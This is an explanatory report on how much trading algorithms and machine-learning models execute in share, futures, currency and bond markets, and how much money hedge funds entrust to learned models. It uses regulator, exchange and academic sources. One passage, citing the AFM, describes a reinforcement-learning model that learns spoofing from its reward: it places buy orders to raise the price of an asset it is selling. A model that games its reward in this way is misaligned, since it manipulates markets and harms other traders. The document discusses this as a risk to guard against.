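The study group surveyed 70 banks, funds and other participants, mostly in late 2019. About half of the large institutions used execution algorithms, and these users put about 32% of their currency trading through them. If such users accounted for half of all currency trading, the overall share would be about 16%, which fits the estimate. This check is rough because the study group had sought out more sophisticated firms and expected its sample to overstate use.

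Use of execution algorithms varied widely even among central banks. Of the 15 in the survey, ten didn't use them, and one used them for almost 90% of its trading. All those that used them had people watching while the programs ran.

The 10–20% covers only execution algorithms. The study group deliberately left out market-making algorithms and those that hedge funds and trading firms use to seek their own profits. Both are algorithmic trading, and high-frequency firms depend on them. The treasurer in the example may well have clicked on a price set by a bank's program, and her trade would appear in the 70% but not in the 10–20%. The algorithmic share of spot trading must therefore be higher than the share of execution algorithms, but the BIS figures don't show by how much.

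Different counting methods also make the estimate harder to compare with the futures figures. The estimate seems to divide the value of trades made through execution algorithms by total turnover, which counts each trade once. The CME figures count both sides of each trade, and on that basis the estimate would be about 5–10%.

Electronic trading has also grown unevenly. The BIS's *FX trade execution* (December 2019) reports that it spread fastest in trades between dealers and their customers, while the electronic share of trading among dealers fell. Dealers were also matching more trades inside their own systems, where outsiders can't see them. The rise from 55% to 70% therefore doesn't show that computers were replacing people at the same rate throughout the market.

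Some writers apply the share to the wrong total. Finextra's *FX Algos Gain Adoption on the Buy Side* refers to a "$6.6 trillion FX spot market", but $6.6 trillion was the daily turnover in 2019 of all currency products, including swaps and forwards, in which the parties agree now to exchange currencies later. Taking 10–20% of that total gives $660 billion to $1.3 trillion a day, more than three times the study group's estimate.

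It is easy to make the same mistake when combining figures from different years. The BIS surveys currency turnover every three years, including in 2022 and 2025, but a new total updates only the denominator of the algorithms' share. Dividing the $200–400 billion traded by execution algorithms in 2020 by 2025 turnover would make their share appear to fall simply because the market had grown. Multiplying the 2025 total by 10–20% would assume that their share had not changed in five years.

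### US Treasuries: the future and the bond

Automated trading is easier to measure in US Treasury futures than in the bonds themselves, because the futures trade at CME, where the order label applies. In October 2015 the head of the CFTC said that automated systems accounted for about 67% of trading in ten-year Treasury note futures, a figure the Congressional Research Service repeats. Haynes and Roberts later found a share of 71.2% for interest-rate futures as a whole.

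The bonds themselves trade through dealers and on several separate platforms that CME's label doesn't cover, so the futures figure doesn't show how much bond trading is automated. Programs that trade the future often trade the bond too, since the prices move together, and the automated share might be similar on the platforms where dealers trade with one another. It could be far lower in trades between a dealer and a pension fund.

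### Do algorithms execute most of the volume?

All the figures in the table are now history, with none more recent than 2020.

| Market | Best figure | Date of data | What it counts | Out of what | Source | Has anything replaced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | About 55% | 2010 to 2015 | High-frequency trading | All share trading | TABB, in Brattle; Gerig, in Congressional Research Service | It replaced the 60–73% of 2009, and is itself an estimate |
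| European shares | 24–43% | May 2013 | High-frequency firms, or firms that change orders quickly | Value traded in 100 shares on 12 venues | Bouveret and colleagues | Not by the same two methods, as far as is known; the legal definition has changed |
| US futures | About 70% | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Orders labelled automated | All CME volume, both sides | Haynes and Roberts | No later edition known |
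| Spot currencies | 10–20% | 2019–2020 | Execution algorithms only | Daily spot turnover in major currencies | BIS | Newer surveys update turnover but not this share |
| Ten-year Treasury futures | About 67% | 2015 | Automated trading systems | Trading in that contract | Congressional Research Service | In part, by 71.2% for all interest-rate futures in 2016–18 |
| Treasury bonds | No comparable figure | – | – | – | – | – |

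Programs did well over half of the trading in US futures, and more than half in every large product group. The exceptions were small markets in which people know one another or trade rarely. Automated orders made up 23% of volume in dairy futures and about 26% in lumber. They made up none in coal and electricity futures, because practically all of that trading took place off the electronic platform.

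Algorithms probably do most of the trading in US shares, but the widely quoted figures don't prove it. If the 55% counts purchases and sales separately, high-frequency firms alone make up a majority, and execution algorithms add to it. If it is the share of trades with a high-frequency firm on at least one side, those firms could account for as little as 27.5% of purchases and sales together. Execution algorithms would then have to supply more than 22.5 points to make a majority. This is plausible because funds and brokers use them routinely, but it is an inference about how institutions trade, which the consultants did not measure.

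High-frequency trading made up 24% or 43% of the value traded in European shares in 2013, depending on which of ESMA's two main tests is used. For algorithms to account for a majority, slower ones would have had to add between 7 and 26 percentage points. Banks could easily have supplied that, since their trading that was too slow to count as high-frequency made up 39% of all value traded, and much of it was presumably for clients. ESMA later judged that professional trading without algorithms is the exception, which also suggests an algorithmic majority.

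The claim has the least support in spot currencies. Execution algorithms handled at most a fifth of the trading. Adding the programs that quote prices might bring the total above half, since 70% of trading was already electronic, particularly if a trade counts as algorithmic when only one side used an algorithm. Even then, a person on the other side of each of those trades may have decided when to deal and how much to buy. The 84% figure covers only currency futures, which programs have long dominated, and can't stand for the whole currency market because futures are a much smaller market than the one where banks and companies exchange most of their money.

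## Learned models that execute orders and quote prices

Learned models compete with fixed rules in executing orders and making markets, two jobs that produce much of the algorithmic volume. In both, the models make many small decisions within limits that people set.

### Fixed schedules and the Almgren-Chriss model

The simplest execution algorithm splits an order evenly over time. To sell 100,000 shares in five batches an hour apart, it sells 20,000 in each. A volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm splits the order in proportion to the market's expected volume. If a fifth of the day's trading usually comes in the last half hour, the algorithm saves a fifth of the order for then. This way, the seller should get close to the day's average price.

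Neither schedule takes account of how much the seller minds risk. Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss added this in a model they published around 2000. Selling quickly increases market impact. Selling slowly leaves more shares unsold for longer, and the price may fall in the meantime for reasons that have nothing to do with the order. The model picks the schedule that minimises

E + λV

where E is the expected cost of market impact, V is the variance of the total cost, and λ measures how much the seller dislikes risk.

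In a simple version, selling n shares in one slice lowers the price of that slice by ηn, so the slice costs ηn². Between slices the price moves at random with standard deviation σ, and the seller bears that movement on the x shares still unsold. E is then η times the sum of the n² terms, and V is σ² times the sum of the x² terms. With N slices and X shares to sell, the best schedule leaves

xₖ = X · sinh(κ(N − k)) / sinh(κN)

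shares unsold after slice k. The number κ comes from 2(cosh κ − 1) = λσ²/η. It rises with the seller's dislike of risk and with the size of the price swings, and falls when impact is more expensive. A high κ means selling most of the shares early, while a κ close to zero gives equal slices. (The full model also includes a lasting fall in the price, but this adds much the same cost to every schedule.)

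Suppose that selling 20,000 shares at once lowers the price by 10 cents, that the price typically moves 50 cents in an hour, and that κ is 0.6.

| Slice | Equal slices | Almgren-Chriss | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 45,400 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 25,200 | 0 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 14,300 | 0 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 8,700 | 0 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 6,400 | 0 |
| Expected impact cost | $10,000 | $15,100 | $50,000 |
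| Standard deviation of cost | $54,800 | $32,100 | $0 |

A seller using the Almgren-Chriss schedule expects to pay about $5,100 more than with equal slices, but the uncertainty in the cost is about 40% lower. Because price changes are unpredictable in the basic model, the program can calculate the whole schedule before the first sale, and later market data would not change it.

### Execution by reinforcement learning

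Real order books contain some information about where prices will move in the next few seconds. If far more shares are waiting to be bought than sold, a seller may get a better price by waiting. A programmer could write rules for such cases, but reinforcement learning instead trains a model by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the highest total reward.

For the sale above, the state might include the shares left, the time left, the gap between the best bid and offer, and the quantities waiting on each side. The possible actions might be to sell 500 shares now, to offer 500 at a slightly higher price, or to do nothing. The reward could be the amount by which each sale beats the price at the start, with a penalty for any shares left at the end. Training estimates a value for each action a in each state s:

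Q(s, a) = average of [r + the best Q available in the next state]

Here r is the immediate reward, and the second term makes the model plan ahead. Waiting may bring a better price on the next 500 shares but leave too many to sell in the last ten minutes.

*Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, describes training algorithms in either a simulator or a real market. If cancelling an order in some situation tended to come before a profitable finish, the algorithm becomes more likely to cancel in similar situations.

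Practising in a real market costs money, so developers have good reason to start with a simulator, usually built from past order books. But the traders in that data can't react to the model's orders, so the developers have to assume how far those orders would have moved the price, much as Almgren and Chriss had to assume η. If they assume too little market impact, the model learns to sell too fast.

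A model can also learn harmful behaviour from its reward. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) gives the example of a model that has an asset to sell but submits buy orders, because these attract other buyers and raise the price. This is the spoofing that Michael Wellman feared a program might learn without being told to. The AFM warns that building integrity rules into the objective may not remove such behaviour, and that later training can weaken those rules. Limiting the program's actions is more dependable, because an execution program that can't submit buy orders can't spoof in this way, whatever it learned in training.

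### Nasdaq's learned waiting time

Nasdaq, the American exchange operator, uses reinforcement learning to set how long certain orders must wait. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) includes Nasdaq's unusually detailed description of the system.

The Midpoint Extended Life Order (M-ELO) is a hidden order that trades halfway between the best bid and the best offer, but only after a required wait. The wait protects patient investors from traders who would deal with them just before the price moves. Nasdaq set it at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. Customers told Nasdaq that even this was sometimes too long and made them miss trades. A shorter wait would be enough only when prices were steady, so Nasdaq trained a model to vary the wait for each share.

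| Part of the system | Nasdaq's design |
|---|---|
| State | 142 kinds of data on the market and on M-ELO orders |
| Action, every 30 seconds | Keep the wait, or change it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds up or down |
| Reward | More orders filled, and smaller price moves against them after the trade |
| Simulator | A model of M-ELO trading in 380 of 6,257 securities, from the first quarter of 2022 |
| Normal bounds | 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds, starting each day at 1.25 |
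| Override | 12 milliseconds for at least 750 milliseconds when the price is unusually unstable |

A fixed rule triggers the override, with no input from the learned model. After every change in the best bid or offer, the system measures the midpoint's range over the past three seconds and compares it with a threshold that would have counted about 1% of the previous day as unstable.

Nasdaq retrains the model each week outside market hours and uses the new version only if it performs better. Between retrainings, the same conditions should produce the same decision. The exchange needs the SEC's approval to change the inputs, the bounds or the size of the steps, but not to change the weight of each input. It must keep every old version for the SEC to inspect, and must warn traders if it expects a new version to change results by 10% or more.

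Nasdaq reported a 31.7% improvement in simulation. This figure is the sum of a 20.3% rise in the fill rate (the share of orders that trade) and an 11.4% reduction in mark-outs (how far the price moves against an order afterwards), so it does not measure a fall in investors' costs.

The results in real trading are disputed. Basar (2024) reports in *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* that Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, told investors in July 2024 that volume had risen 20% and fill rates had improved 20%. But in Nasdaq's monthly statistics, fill rates for every order size were lower in May 2024 than in March, before the rollout began. They fell from 86% to 80% for orders of up to 100 shares and from 10.9% to 10.3% for those above 5,000. Most mark-outs also worsened. Neither set of figures is enough to judge the model, because Friedman's have no stated baseline and the monthly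 comparison covers only two months, with the rollout unfinished until mid-May.

The model has very little authority. It controls only how long the order waits, in fractions of a millisecond. The investor chooses the share, whether to buy or sell, and the size of the order, and the market sets the midpoint price.

### Banks' execution systems

Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) has a learned model handle more of the execution step. RBC launched its Aiden platform in 2020, according to Verdict, and the platform's first algorithm targeted the volume-weighted average price. The bank offered Aiden to clients trading American and Canadian shares and, about a year later, was preparing to launch it in Europe, according to Markets Media's *RBC to Expand AI-Based Electronic Trading Platform*. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* reports a plan to apply the same method to currencies and interest-rate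 products.

A later version, Aiden Arrival, is designed to match the price at the moment the order arrives. Finextra's *RBC Capital Markets unveils algo for AI-based e-trading platform* describes a model that uses more than 300 data inputs and controls several aspects of each order, within guardrails. Such a model can affect the price a client gets far more than Nasdaq's timer can, but it can't decide whether the client should sell.

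RBC Borealis, the bank's research arm, claims in *About Aiden* that the system adjusts to changing conditions in real time. This could mean that a fixed model responds to new data or that the model itself changes during the day. The announcement suggests the second, since it describes the algorithm as gaining experience in real time, but marketing language is weak evidence of how often a bank retrains its models. The bank is also describing its own product, so its claims can't replace an independent comparison with ordinary VWAP trading.

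Learned execution has spread beyond RBC. The AFM describes brokers using AI to split orders and choose between venues. In the introduction to its annual survey of execution algorithms, the trade magazine The TRADE (2026) describes a shift from static rules to models that respond to market conditions. But an algorithm can respond to the market without learning, for example by following a simple, fixed rule to sell 10% of whatever volume appears.

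### How a program makes a market

A basic market-making program needs a forecast of the price a moment from now (f), half the gap it wants between its bid and its offer (h), and an adjustment for the shares it already holds (q):

- bid = f − h − cq
- offer = f + h − cq

Suppose the program forecasts $50.01 and uses a gap of four cents. If it holds no shares, it bids $49.99 and offers at $50.03. If it has bought 3,000 shares and c is one cent per thousand, both prices drop by three cents, to $49.96 and $50.00. The lower prices encourage other traders to buy from the program and discourage them from selling to it, so its holding tends to shrink. A hard limit stops it from buying if the holding grows too large.

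The gap between a market maker's buying and selling prices has to cover its losses to traders who know more. If the price is about to fall, those traders will sell to the market maker before it does. A good short-term forecast lets the market maker lower its bid in time, so better predictions can narrow the gap for everyone.

The AFM found that firms mostly used machine learning for the forecast, although it could set any of these quantities. In 2022 it questioned four major proprietary traders, which trade with their own money. In shares and futures, 80–100% of their trading algorithms had a machine-learning component. The report describes models with hundreds or thousands of inputs, mostly recent prices and the quantities in the order book. Firms updated the models' weights regularly. For options, they used machine learning more to estimate quantities such as volatility.

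Programmers wrote the rules for acting on a forecast. For example, a simple algorithm might send a buy order whenever the model predicts a higher price one second ahead. None of the firms used reinforcement learning to choose the action, though most thought it promising. By 2026 the AFM was describing market makers' forecasting models as "self-learning", so practice may have changed.

The AFM treats an algorithm's decision logic as unchanged when a learned forecast replaces a hand-written one, but it concedes that one could argue the opposite. The opposite view seems better for trading authority, because under a rule like "buy when the forecast is up", whoever or whatever makes the forecast determines whether the algorithm buys. The fixed code does limit the algorithm to a few actions, and the traders told the AFM that this made it unlikely that their models would learn to manipulate prices.

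It is easier to mislead such models through their input data than to tamper with the models themselves. They use the order book to estimate demand, so spoofing can shift their forecasts. The AFM adds that firms with similar data may be able to work out which inputs matter to their rivals' models. A firm whose model combines a thousand inputs may take longer to notice the manipulation.

### What XTX and its rivals disclose

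XTX Markets, a London trading firm, describes its methods in a set of slides, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* (2026). The firm uses deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and relies less on people to choose the inputs. According to the slides, this is hard because most price movement is noise, the useful patterns are weak and change over time, and a powerful model easily finds patterns that predict nothing.

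A forecast only slightly better than chance is of little use for one large bet, but it can earn a firm a fairly reliable profit over many small, independent trades. Suppose a forecast is right 51% of the time and each trade wins or loses $1, so the average profit is two cents per trade. After 100 trades the firm expects to be $2 ahead, but luck typically moves the result by $10 either way. After 10,000 trades it expects to be $200 ahead, give or take about $100, and after a million it expects to be $20,000 ahead, give or take $1,000.

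Most of the figures on XTX Markets' size come from the firm itself. It claims on its website to trade $250 billion a day and to have 300 employees and more than 25,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train most large models. Markets Media's *XTX Markets to Invest Over €1bn in Data Centre in Finland* (2025) describes the firm's plan for up to five buildings, the first with 22.5 megawatts of computing power. XTX has since started building a second, according to BeBeez.

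The $250 billion adds together shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and cryptocurrencies, so it can't be compared with the turnover of any one market. XTX Markets (2026) cites an outside ranking, from the research firm Rosenblatt, that covers only the British and European shares that trading firms deal in directly with clients. XTX came first in 2025 with €177 billion, or €693 million a day, which is around 0.3% of the daily total on its website. Finance Magnates' *XTX Markets Posts 50% Profit Jump to £1.28 Billion on Trading Surge* gives a profit figure, which is evidence of how much anyone could earn this way, but not of which trades a learned model decided.

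Hudson River Trading, Jane Street and Citadel Securities, three large American rivals, also promote their work on machine learning. Their total volumes would be no better as a measure of how much trading uses machine learning, because a firm can trade with learned forecasts in one market and simple rules in another.

XTX expects the cost of computing to drive some market makers out and keep new ones from entering. It has an obvious interest in clients believing that only the biggest spenders can compete. But it also warns that having very few firms at the centre of the market could make the market fragile, which is unlikely to help it attract clients.

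### Authority over prices, with little at stake in each trade

A market-making program has full authority over each trade, since no person could approve quotes that change many times a second. But it can't build up much of a position. For example, a program that may hold at most 10,000 shares at $50 each could trade 5 million shares in a day, adding $250 million to the day's volume, without ever having more than $500,000 invested. This fits Haynes and Roberts's finding that large automated traders in futures often held positions for under a minute.

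The program's trades also depend on what other traders need. It can make buying from it more or less attractive, but it trades only when someone accepts its price. A pension fund's trustees make far fewer decisions, but a single decision can move more money, and for longer, than the program could in a year of trading.

Learned models can still cost that fund money. The AFM describes how an adaptive algorithm might recognise the steady buying from a large order and buy ahead of it, so that the fund pays more for the rest. Equal slices at equal intervals are easy to recognise, which gives brokers another reason to use learned models to vary their schedules. The fund may respond by moving its trades away from public exchanges. Market makers also affect the whole market when they stop quoting, as high-frequency firms did during the Flash Crash.

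### Nobody is known to have measured the learned share

No regulator, exchange or trading firm is known to have published the share of total volume that learned models account for. Regulation Tomorrow's *AFM publishes market watch on algorithmic trading* (2023) reports that about 75% of transactions on Dutch venues are algorithmic. Multiplying this by 80–100% gives 60–75%, but that range is not a reliable estimate of the learned-model share.

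The calculation is wrong because the two percentages measure different things. The 75% includes execution algorithms, which the AFM left out of its machine-learning study, and firms from outside the Netherlands carry out most of those trades. The 80–100% is the share of algorithms at four Dutch firms that use machine learning, regardless of how much each algorithm trades. If eight of a firm's ten algorithms use machine learning, the other two could still do most of its trading.

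Any measurement would also depend heavily on what counts as machine learning. The AFM includes linear regression, a statistical method much older than electronic computers, as well as neural networks. If using a regression at any step were enough, the proportion of trading that qualified would probably be high in heavily traded shares and futures. Counting only programs in which a learned model itself chooses the action would have found none at the four firms in 2022.

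## Machine learning in hedge funds that choose positions

Hedge funds are private funds for institutions and wealthy people that can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. They often hold positions for much longer than market makers do, so the money invested is a better measure of a model's authority than the volume traded. The best public estimate is that AI-driven hedge funds in the US held about $12 billion in 2024, a little over 1% of the hedge fund assets in the database used for the estimate. The real total could be several times larger, because the biggest systematic firms disclose little about which of their forecasts come from machine learning.

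### Written rules and learned forecasts

A systematic fund uses programs to turn data into positions, but those programs don't have to use machine learning. People can write the rules themselves, perhaps after studying past prices. For example, a trend-following fund might buy a futures contract whose price has risen over the past year and bet against one whose price has fallen. A factor fund might rank companies by cheapness, profitability and last year's return, average the three ranks and buy shares in the top tenth.

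A fund that forecasts with machine learning can start from the same three numbers for each company, but a fitting procedure determines how to combine them. The fitted model might give cheapness a lot of weight for companies with rising profits and none for the rest.

According to an article quoted on the website of Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge fund firms, people train the machine that determines the investment rules in the firm's "artificial investment associate" (AIA). In Bridgewater's other strategies, AI techniques help people turn their intuition into a system.

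Funds don't agree on what to call these programs. In 2023 and 2024, Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2024) questioned six firms. Citadel rejected the term "AI trading". Renaissance Technologies preferred "machine learning", which it said it had used in trading for at least 30 years. Numerai said it did no AI trading, by which it meant trades placed by fully autonomous systems, although the press had described it as letting an AI choose every trade. The staff concluded that all six firms' systems met the definition of AI in a 2019 law. MFA, a trade group for hedge funds, called the report partisan and unrepresentative of the industry.

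### From data to positions

Suppose a fund follows 1,000 companies and trades once a month. Its staff first assemble a row of numbers, called features, for each company in each past month. These might include the share price relative to profits and the latest change in analysts' forecasts. Each row must contain only what investors knew at the time, because a profit figure that the company corrected a year later would give the model information from the future. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* therefore stresses that its economic database is "bitemporally-modeled", meaning it records both the date a figure describes and the date it became known.

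The model then learns to predict the next month's return from these rows. Numerai gets many of its forecasts from outsiders, who train their own models on its data and submit predictions daily. At WorldQuant, another of the six firms, employees write small forecasting models called alphas. Alphas that pass review go into a library, and portfolio managers combine them, sometimes using machine learning to find the best combination.

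An optimiser turns the combined forecasts into positions. In a simple version, it chooses the weight w of each share in the portfolio to maximise

Σ wᵢαᵢ − (γ/2) Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²

where α is the forecast return, σ is the usual size of the share's price swings and γ is the fund's dislike of risk. (A real optimiser also includes trading costs and the tendency of shares to fall together.) The best weight for each share is α/(γσ²). With γ at 10 and monthly swings of 8%, a forecast of 0.5% gives a weight of 7.8%, and a forecast of 0.2% gives 3.1%. If the fund's risk committee allows no more than 3% in any company, both positions end up at 3%. The model picked the shares, but the committee's limit set the size of each position.

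People usually review the system too, though "human review" can mean approving a model before launch, watching its results or approving each trade. The model lacks the authority to trade on its own only if a person must approve each trade. All six firms told the Senate committee's staff that people review their systems and that they generally don't let machine learning trade independently of people. None named a point at which a person must step in. Renaissance said its staff watch trades and results around the clock and write limits into the code.

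### Why markets are hard to learn from

The best-known academic test of machine-learning forecasts of share returns is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), by Gu, Kelly and Xiu. They used several kinds of model to forecast the returns of almost 30,000 American shares from economic data and 94 characteristics of each company. The data ran from 1957 to 2016, and they tested the forecasts on the last 30 years. Neural networks and decision trees did best, but the best network explained only about 0.4% of the variation in individual shares' monthly returns. That is a correlation of about 0.06 between forecast and result. If returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, such a forecast gets the direction right about 52% of the time.

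This small advantage would have been worth a lot when spread over thousands of shares. Gu, Kelly and Xiu tested a portfolio that bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest. Its Sharpe ratio (the average yearly return above cash divided by the standard deviation of that return) was 1.35, more than double that of a leading strategy based on ordinary regression.

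In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) questioned how much of this profit a fund could collect, finding that returns from learned signals came largely from shares that are difficult to trade. Profits fell considerably when they excluded very small or distressed companies, and fell further after reasonable trading costs because the models changed positions so often. Some profit remained, including in recent years. In *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, Jensen, Kelly, Malamud and Pedersen agree that ignoring trading costs in forecasts leads to poor net returns, but they report better results when the model learns its portfolio weights with those costs included.

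Researchers later disagreed about whether very large models learn anything new. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024) that models with far more parameters than data points can still time the stock market well. Nagel (2025) showed that when such a model trains on only 12 months of data, its forecast is close to an average of those months' returns, with more weight on the recent ones. The model therefore behaves much like a one-line trend-following rule. Kelly and Malamud still defend the broader result, but Nagel's argument is a good reason not to assume that a complicated model makes decisions a simple rule could not.

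Repeated testing makes past results look better than they are. Over ten years, luck alone typically moves the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy about 0.32 away from zero. If researchers test ten unrelated worthless strategies, the best ratio will average about 0.5. If they test 1,000, it will average about 1.0, which would look excellent for a fund. Researchers can hold back a few years of data for a final test, but if they change the model each time it fails, those years in effect become training data.

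In other fields, developers can often fix overfitting by collecting more data. AI Capital Management, a firm trading less than $10 million of its own money, told the Senate committee's staff that this is impossible in finance because markets have only one history, and called overfitting "almost unavoidable".

That one history also mixes periods in which markets worked differently, such as years of high inflation and years of interest rates near zero. Traders also change the patterns by using them, because a share stops being cheap once enough funds have bought it.

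### What fund documents and surveys count

ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) screened 825,000 documents from 44,000 funds for the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in 22 languages. After researchers read the matches and removed funds that only invest in AI companies, 145 funds remained that claimed to use AI in choosing investments. The number on the market rose from 57 in early 2020 to 115 in mid-2023, then fell to 106 in early 2024. Those funds held just over €13 billion, about 0.1% of the assets in the EU's main category of public funds.

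AI appeared to be the main driver of decisions in only about 30% of the funds, which held about 5% of the money, or roughly €650 million. The researchers had to judge this from the wording, so they counted a fund that invested "primarily" through an AI scoring model, but not one that used machine learning "to help identify" shares.

ESMA's figures can miss machine learning models for two reasons. Managers rarely describe supporting tools in these documents, according to slides published by AFG (2026), the French asset managers' association. The sample also contains few alternative funds, the EU legal category that includes hedge funds. The 0.1% is therefore useful evidence about public funds but very weak evidence about hedge funds.

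Morningstar's *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* reports that nearly all of more than 300 asset management firms claimed in conversation to use AI in some form. But among about 3,200 strategies that Morningstar rates, it found meaningful use in fewer than 20 firms, mostly long-established quantitative managers such as AQR and BlackRock. Morningstar attributes the gap partly to "AI washing", in which firms present basic automation as AI.

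Survey figures for AI use vary with how directly the question concerns trading decisions. *Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’* describes a survey by AIMA, the hedge fund trade body, of 150 managers with about $788 billion. Pai (2025), in *Hedge funds accelerate Gen AI adoption as investor scrutiny rises, AIMA finds*, reports that 95% used generative AI in their work. A firm counts towards that 95% even if its only use is an analyst asking a chatbot to summarise a company's accounts.

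The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February and March 2026. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI, but few let it call the shots* reports that 55% said they had integrated AI into the investment process for at least one strategy. Only 5%, or at most seven firms, used it for "autonomous or semi-autonomous decision-making for investment recommendations or trades", which includes models that only recommend a share to a person.

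Two other surveys also found that investors use AI less for trading and execution than for other work. In a survey by the consultancy 27four, 90% of the South African managers who said how they used AI used it for research, 21% for building portfolios and 2% for trading and execution, according to iAfrica's *82% of South African Investment Managers Use AI*. Bloomberg's *AI Isn’t Replacing Credit Hedge Fund Traders Yet, Barclays Says* reports on a Barclays survey of 410 credit investors, in which 72% of the hedge funds used AI daily, but 77% said it played a limited role in trading and execution.

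All these percentages are shares of firms, not of money, and a manager who says yes may use a learned model for only one small fund. The answers also depend on what respondents think "AI" means. A-Team Insight's *GenAI Yet to Dominate Quant Teams, Bloomberg Survey Finds* covers a survey of 150 heads of quantitative teams in which machine learning was well established, but 54% had not adopted generative AI.

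### Funds that hand over the choice

Bridgewater is the clearest documented case of a large firm giving a machine-learning system its own fund. In December 2023, it told the Senate committee that it used no machine learning in its investment process, except to help staff estimate trading costs. Seven months later, it launched a fund of about $2 billion that relies mainly on machine learning. It had first tried the strategy with about $100 million from its main fund, Pure Alpha, according to Fortune (2024).

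Before the fund launched, The Wealth Advisor reported that AI would drive everything from forming investment ideas to executing trades, while people would control risk and could stop the system with a manual kill switch. If the fund works this way, the system has broad authority to trade within the risk limits people set. Experienced investors also give feedback to Bridgewater's AI systems, so the investors' judgement can affect later decisions without anyone approving a particular trade.

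The strategy has grown, but its size is uncertain. In March 2026 the trade site HedgeCo.Net reported in *Bridgewater* that the strategy had passed $5 billion. HedgeFundsList's *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP*, a copy of regulatory data filed that month, lists $3.3 billion in gross assets for the main fund. The higher figure may be more recent, or may include client money held outside that fund. Either amount is small beside the firm's $150 billion in regulatory assets, a measure that includes borrowed money. Bridgewater says it ultimately wants AI to transform Pure Alpha's investment process as well.

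Numerai is smaller but has relied on learned forecasts from the start. It managed $320 million in July 2023. It now manages more than $900 million, up from about $540 million a year earlier, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*. It plans to restrict new investment, as funds often do when they worry that more money would reduce returns. Newer firms such as Abundance let agents built on language models choose the shares and the size of each bet, mostly with the firm's own capital so far, according to News India Times' *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots*.

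Much less is public about the largest quantitative managers. Renaissance confirms that it uses machine learning but doesn't say what share of its positions depends on it. AQR, Man Group and Two Sigma are also known for quantitative investing, but there appears to be no public figure for how much of their money follows learned forecasts rather than rules that people wrote. Their total assets don't show this split, since one portfolio may combine both. Chuang and Kuan (2025) note that hedge fund managers tend to avoid specific descriptions of their strategies so that they can change them later.

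### Do the funds perform better?

European funds that claim to use AI have performed about as well as the rest. ESMA compared the two groups' alphas, meaning returns beyond a benchmark, over 12 quarters to mid-2024. After costs, the AI equity funds averaged −0.37% a quarter and other equity funds −0.35%. The comparison included only 35 AI funds, so the data would also fit an AI advantage of 0.19 percentage points a quarter or a slightly larger disadvantage.

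Three years is also a short time to judge skill. A fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of returns before its average is two standard errors above zero. The comparison also left out funds with fewer than eight quarters of data. This helps measure returns, but it creates survivorship bias by excluding any fund that failed within two years.

American studies of public funds differ slightly on whether AI-run funds outperform those run by people. According to ESMA, Praxmarer and Simon (2024) found that AI-managed mutual funds did about as well as those run by people. A study by Chen and Ren, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do AI-powered mutual funds outperform the market?* (2021), found that AI-powered funds beat similar funds run by people but not the market. Both can be true because the average actively managed fund trails the market after costs. Chen and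 Ren attribute the advantage over human-run funds to lower trading costs, better choice of shares and fewer behavioural biases. The blogger doubted that "AI-powered" was well defined.

*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026), the largest study of hedge funds, classified 7,896 American funds. It labelled a fund AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned using AI techniques to make predictions and trading signals. NBER's summary of the results, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), reports that before 2017 these funds beat others by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or roughly 6% a year. Since then the difference has been statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for funds that adopted AI early.

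AI-driven funds might perform better because better firms adopt AI. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared AI-driven funds with other funds run by the same firm and found that the AI funds did better by about 0.35 percentage points a month. This makes differences between firms a weaker explanation, though a firm may still give its AI fund the best staff or data.

Survivorship and labelling could especially distort the early advantage. Hedge funds choose whether to report to commercial databases, so a fund can stop reporting when it is losing money, or join after a good start and supply its earlier record. Chen and colleagues used descriptions from each year, which should reduce the bias from funds that added AI to their descriptions only after doing well. But a description doesn't show how much a fund's model decided.

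An August 2025 draft of the study, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, reported that AI funds' returns moved together more than those of other funds, but the 2026 version reports that they move together less. Both versions report the decline in outperformance, which makes it the safer result to rely on.

### How much money follows learned models

The estimate of about $12 billion in AI-driven funds comes from Chen and colleagues' classification. This is about 1.2–1.4% of the assets in their database, which implies a total of $860 billion to $1 trillion. The Senate committee puts hedge fund assets at over $5 trillion, which it describes as American, but the page it cites gives a worldwide total. The database therefore appears to cover a fifth of the industry or less. If AI-driven funds had the same share of the whole industry, they would hold $60–70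 billion.

That extrapolation could be badly wrong, because secretive quantitative firms have little reason to report to a database. Renaissance had over $106 billion in regulatory assets when the Senate committee's staff examined it. If it used machine-learning forecasts to choose most of its positions, it alone would exceed the whole estimate, though the regulatory figure includes borrowed money.

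The $12 billion isn't a firm minimum either, because some of the funds may use AI for only a few of their signals, just as AI was the main driver for only a small part of the money in ESMA's sample. On the other hand, the figure is for 2024, and Bridgewater's fund has since grown enough to raise the total noticeably.

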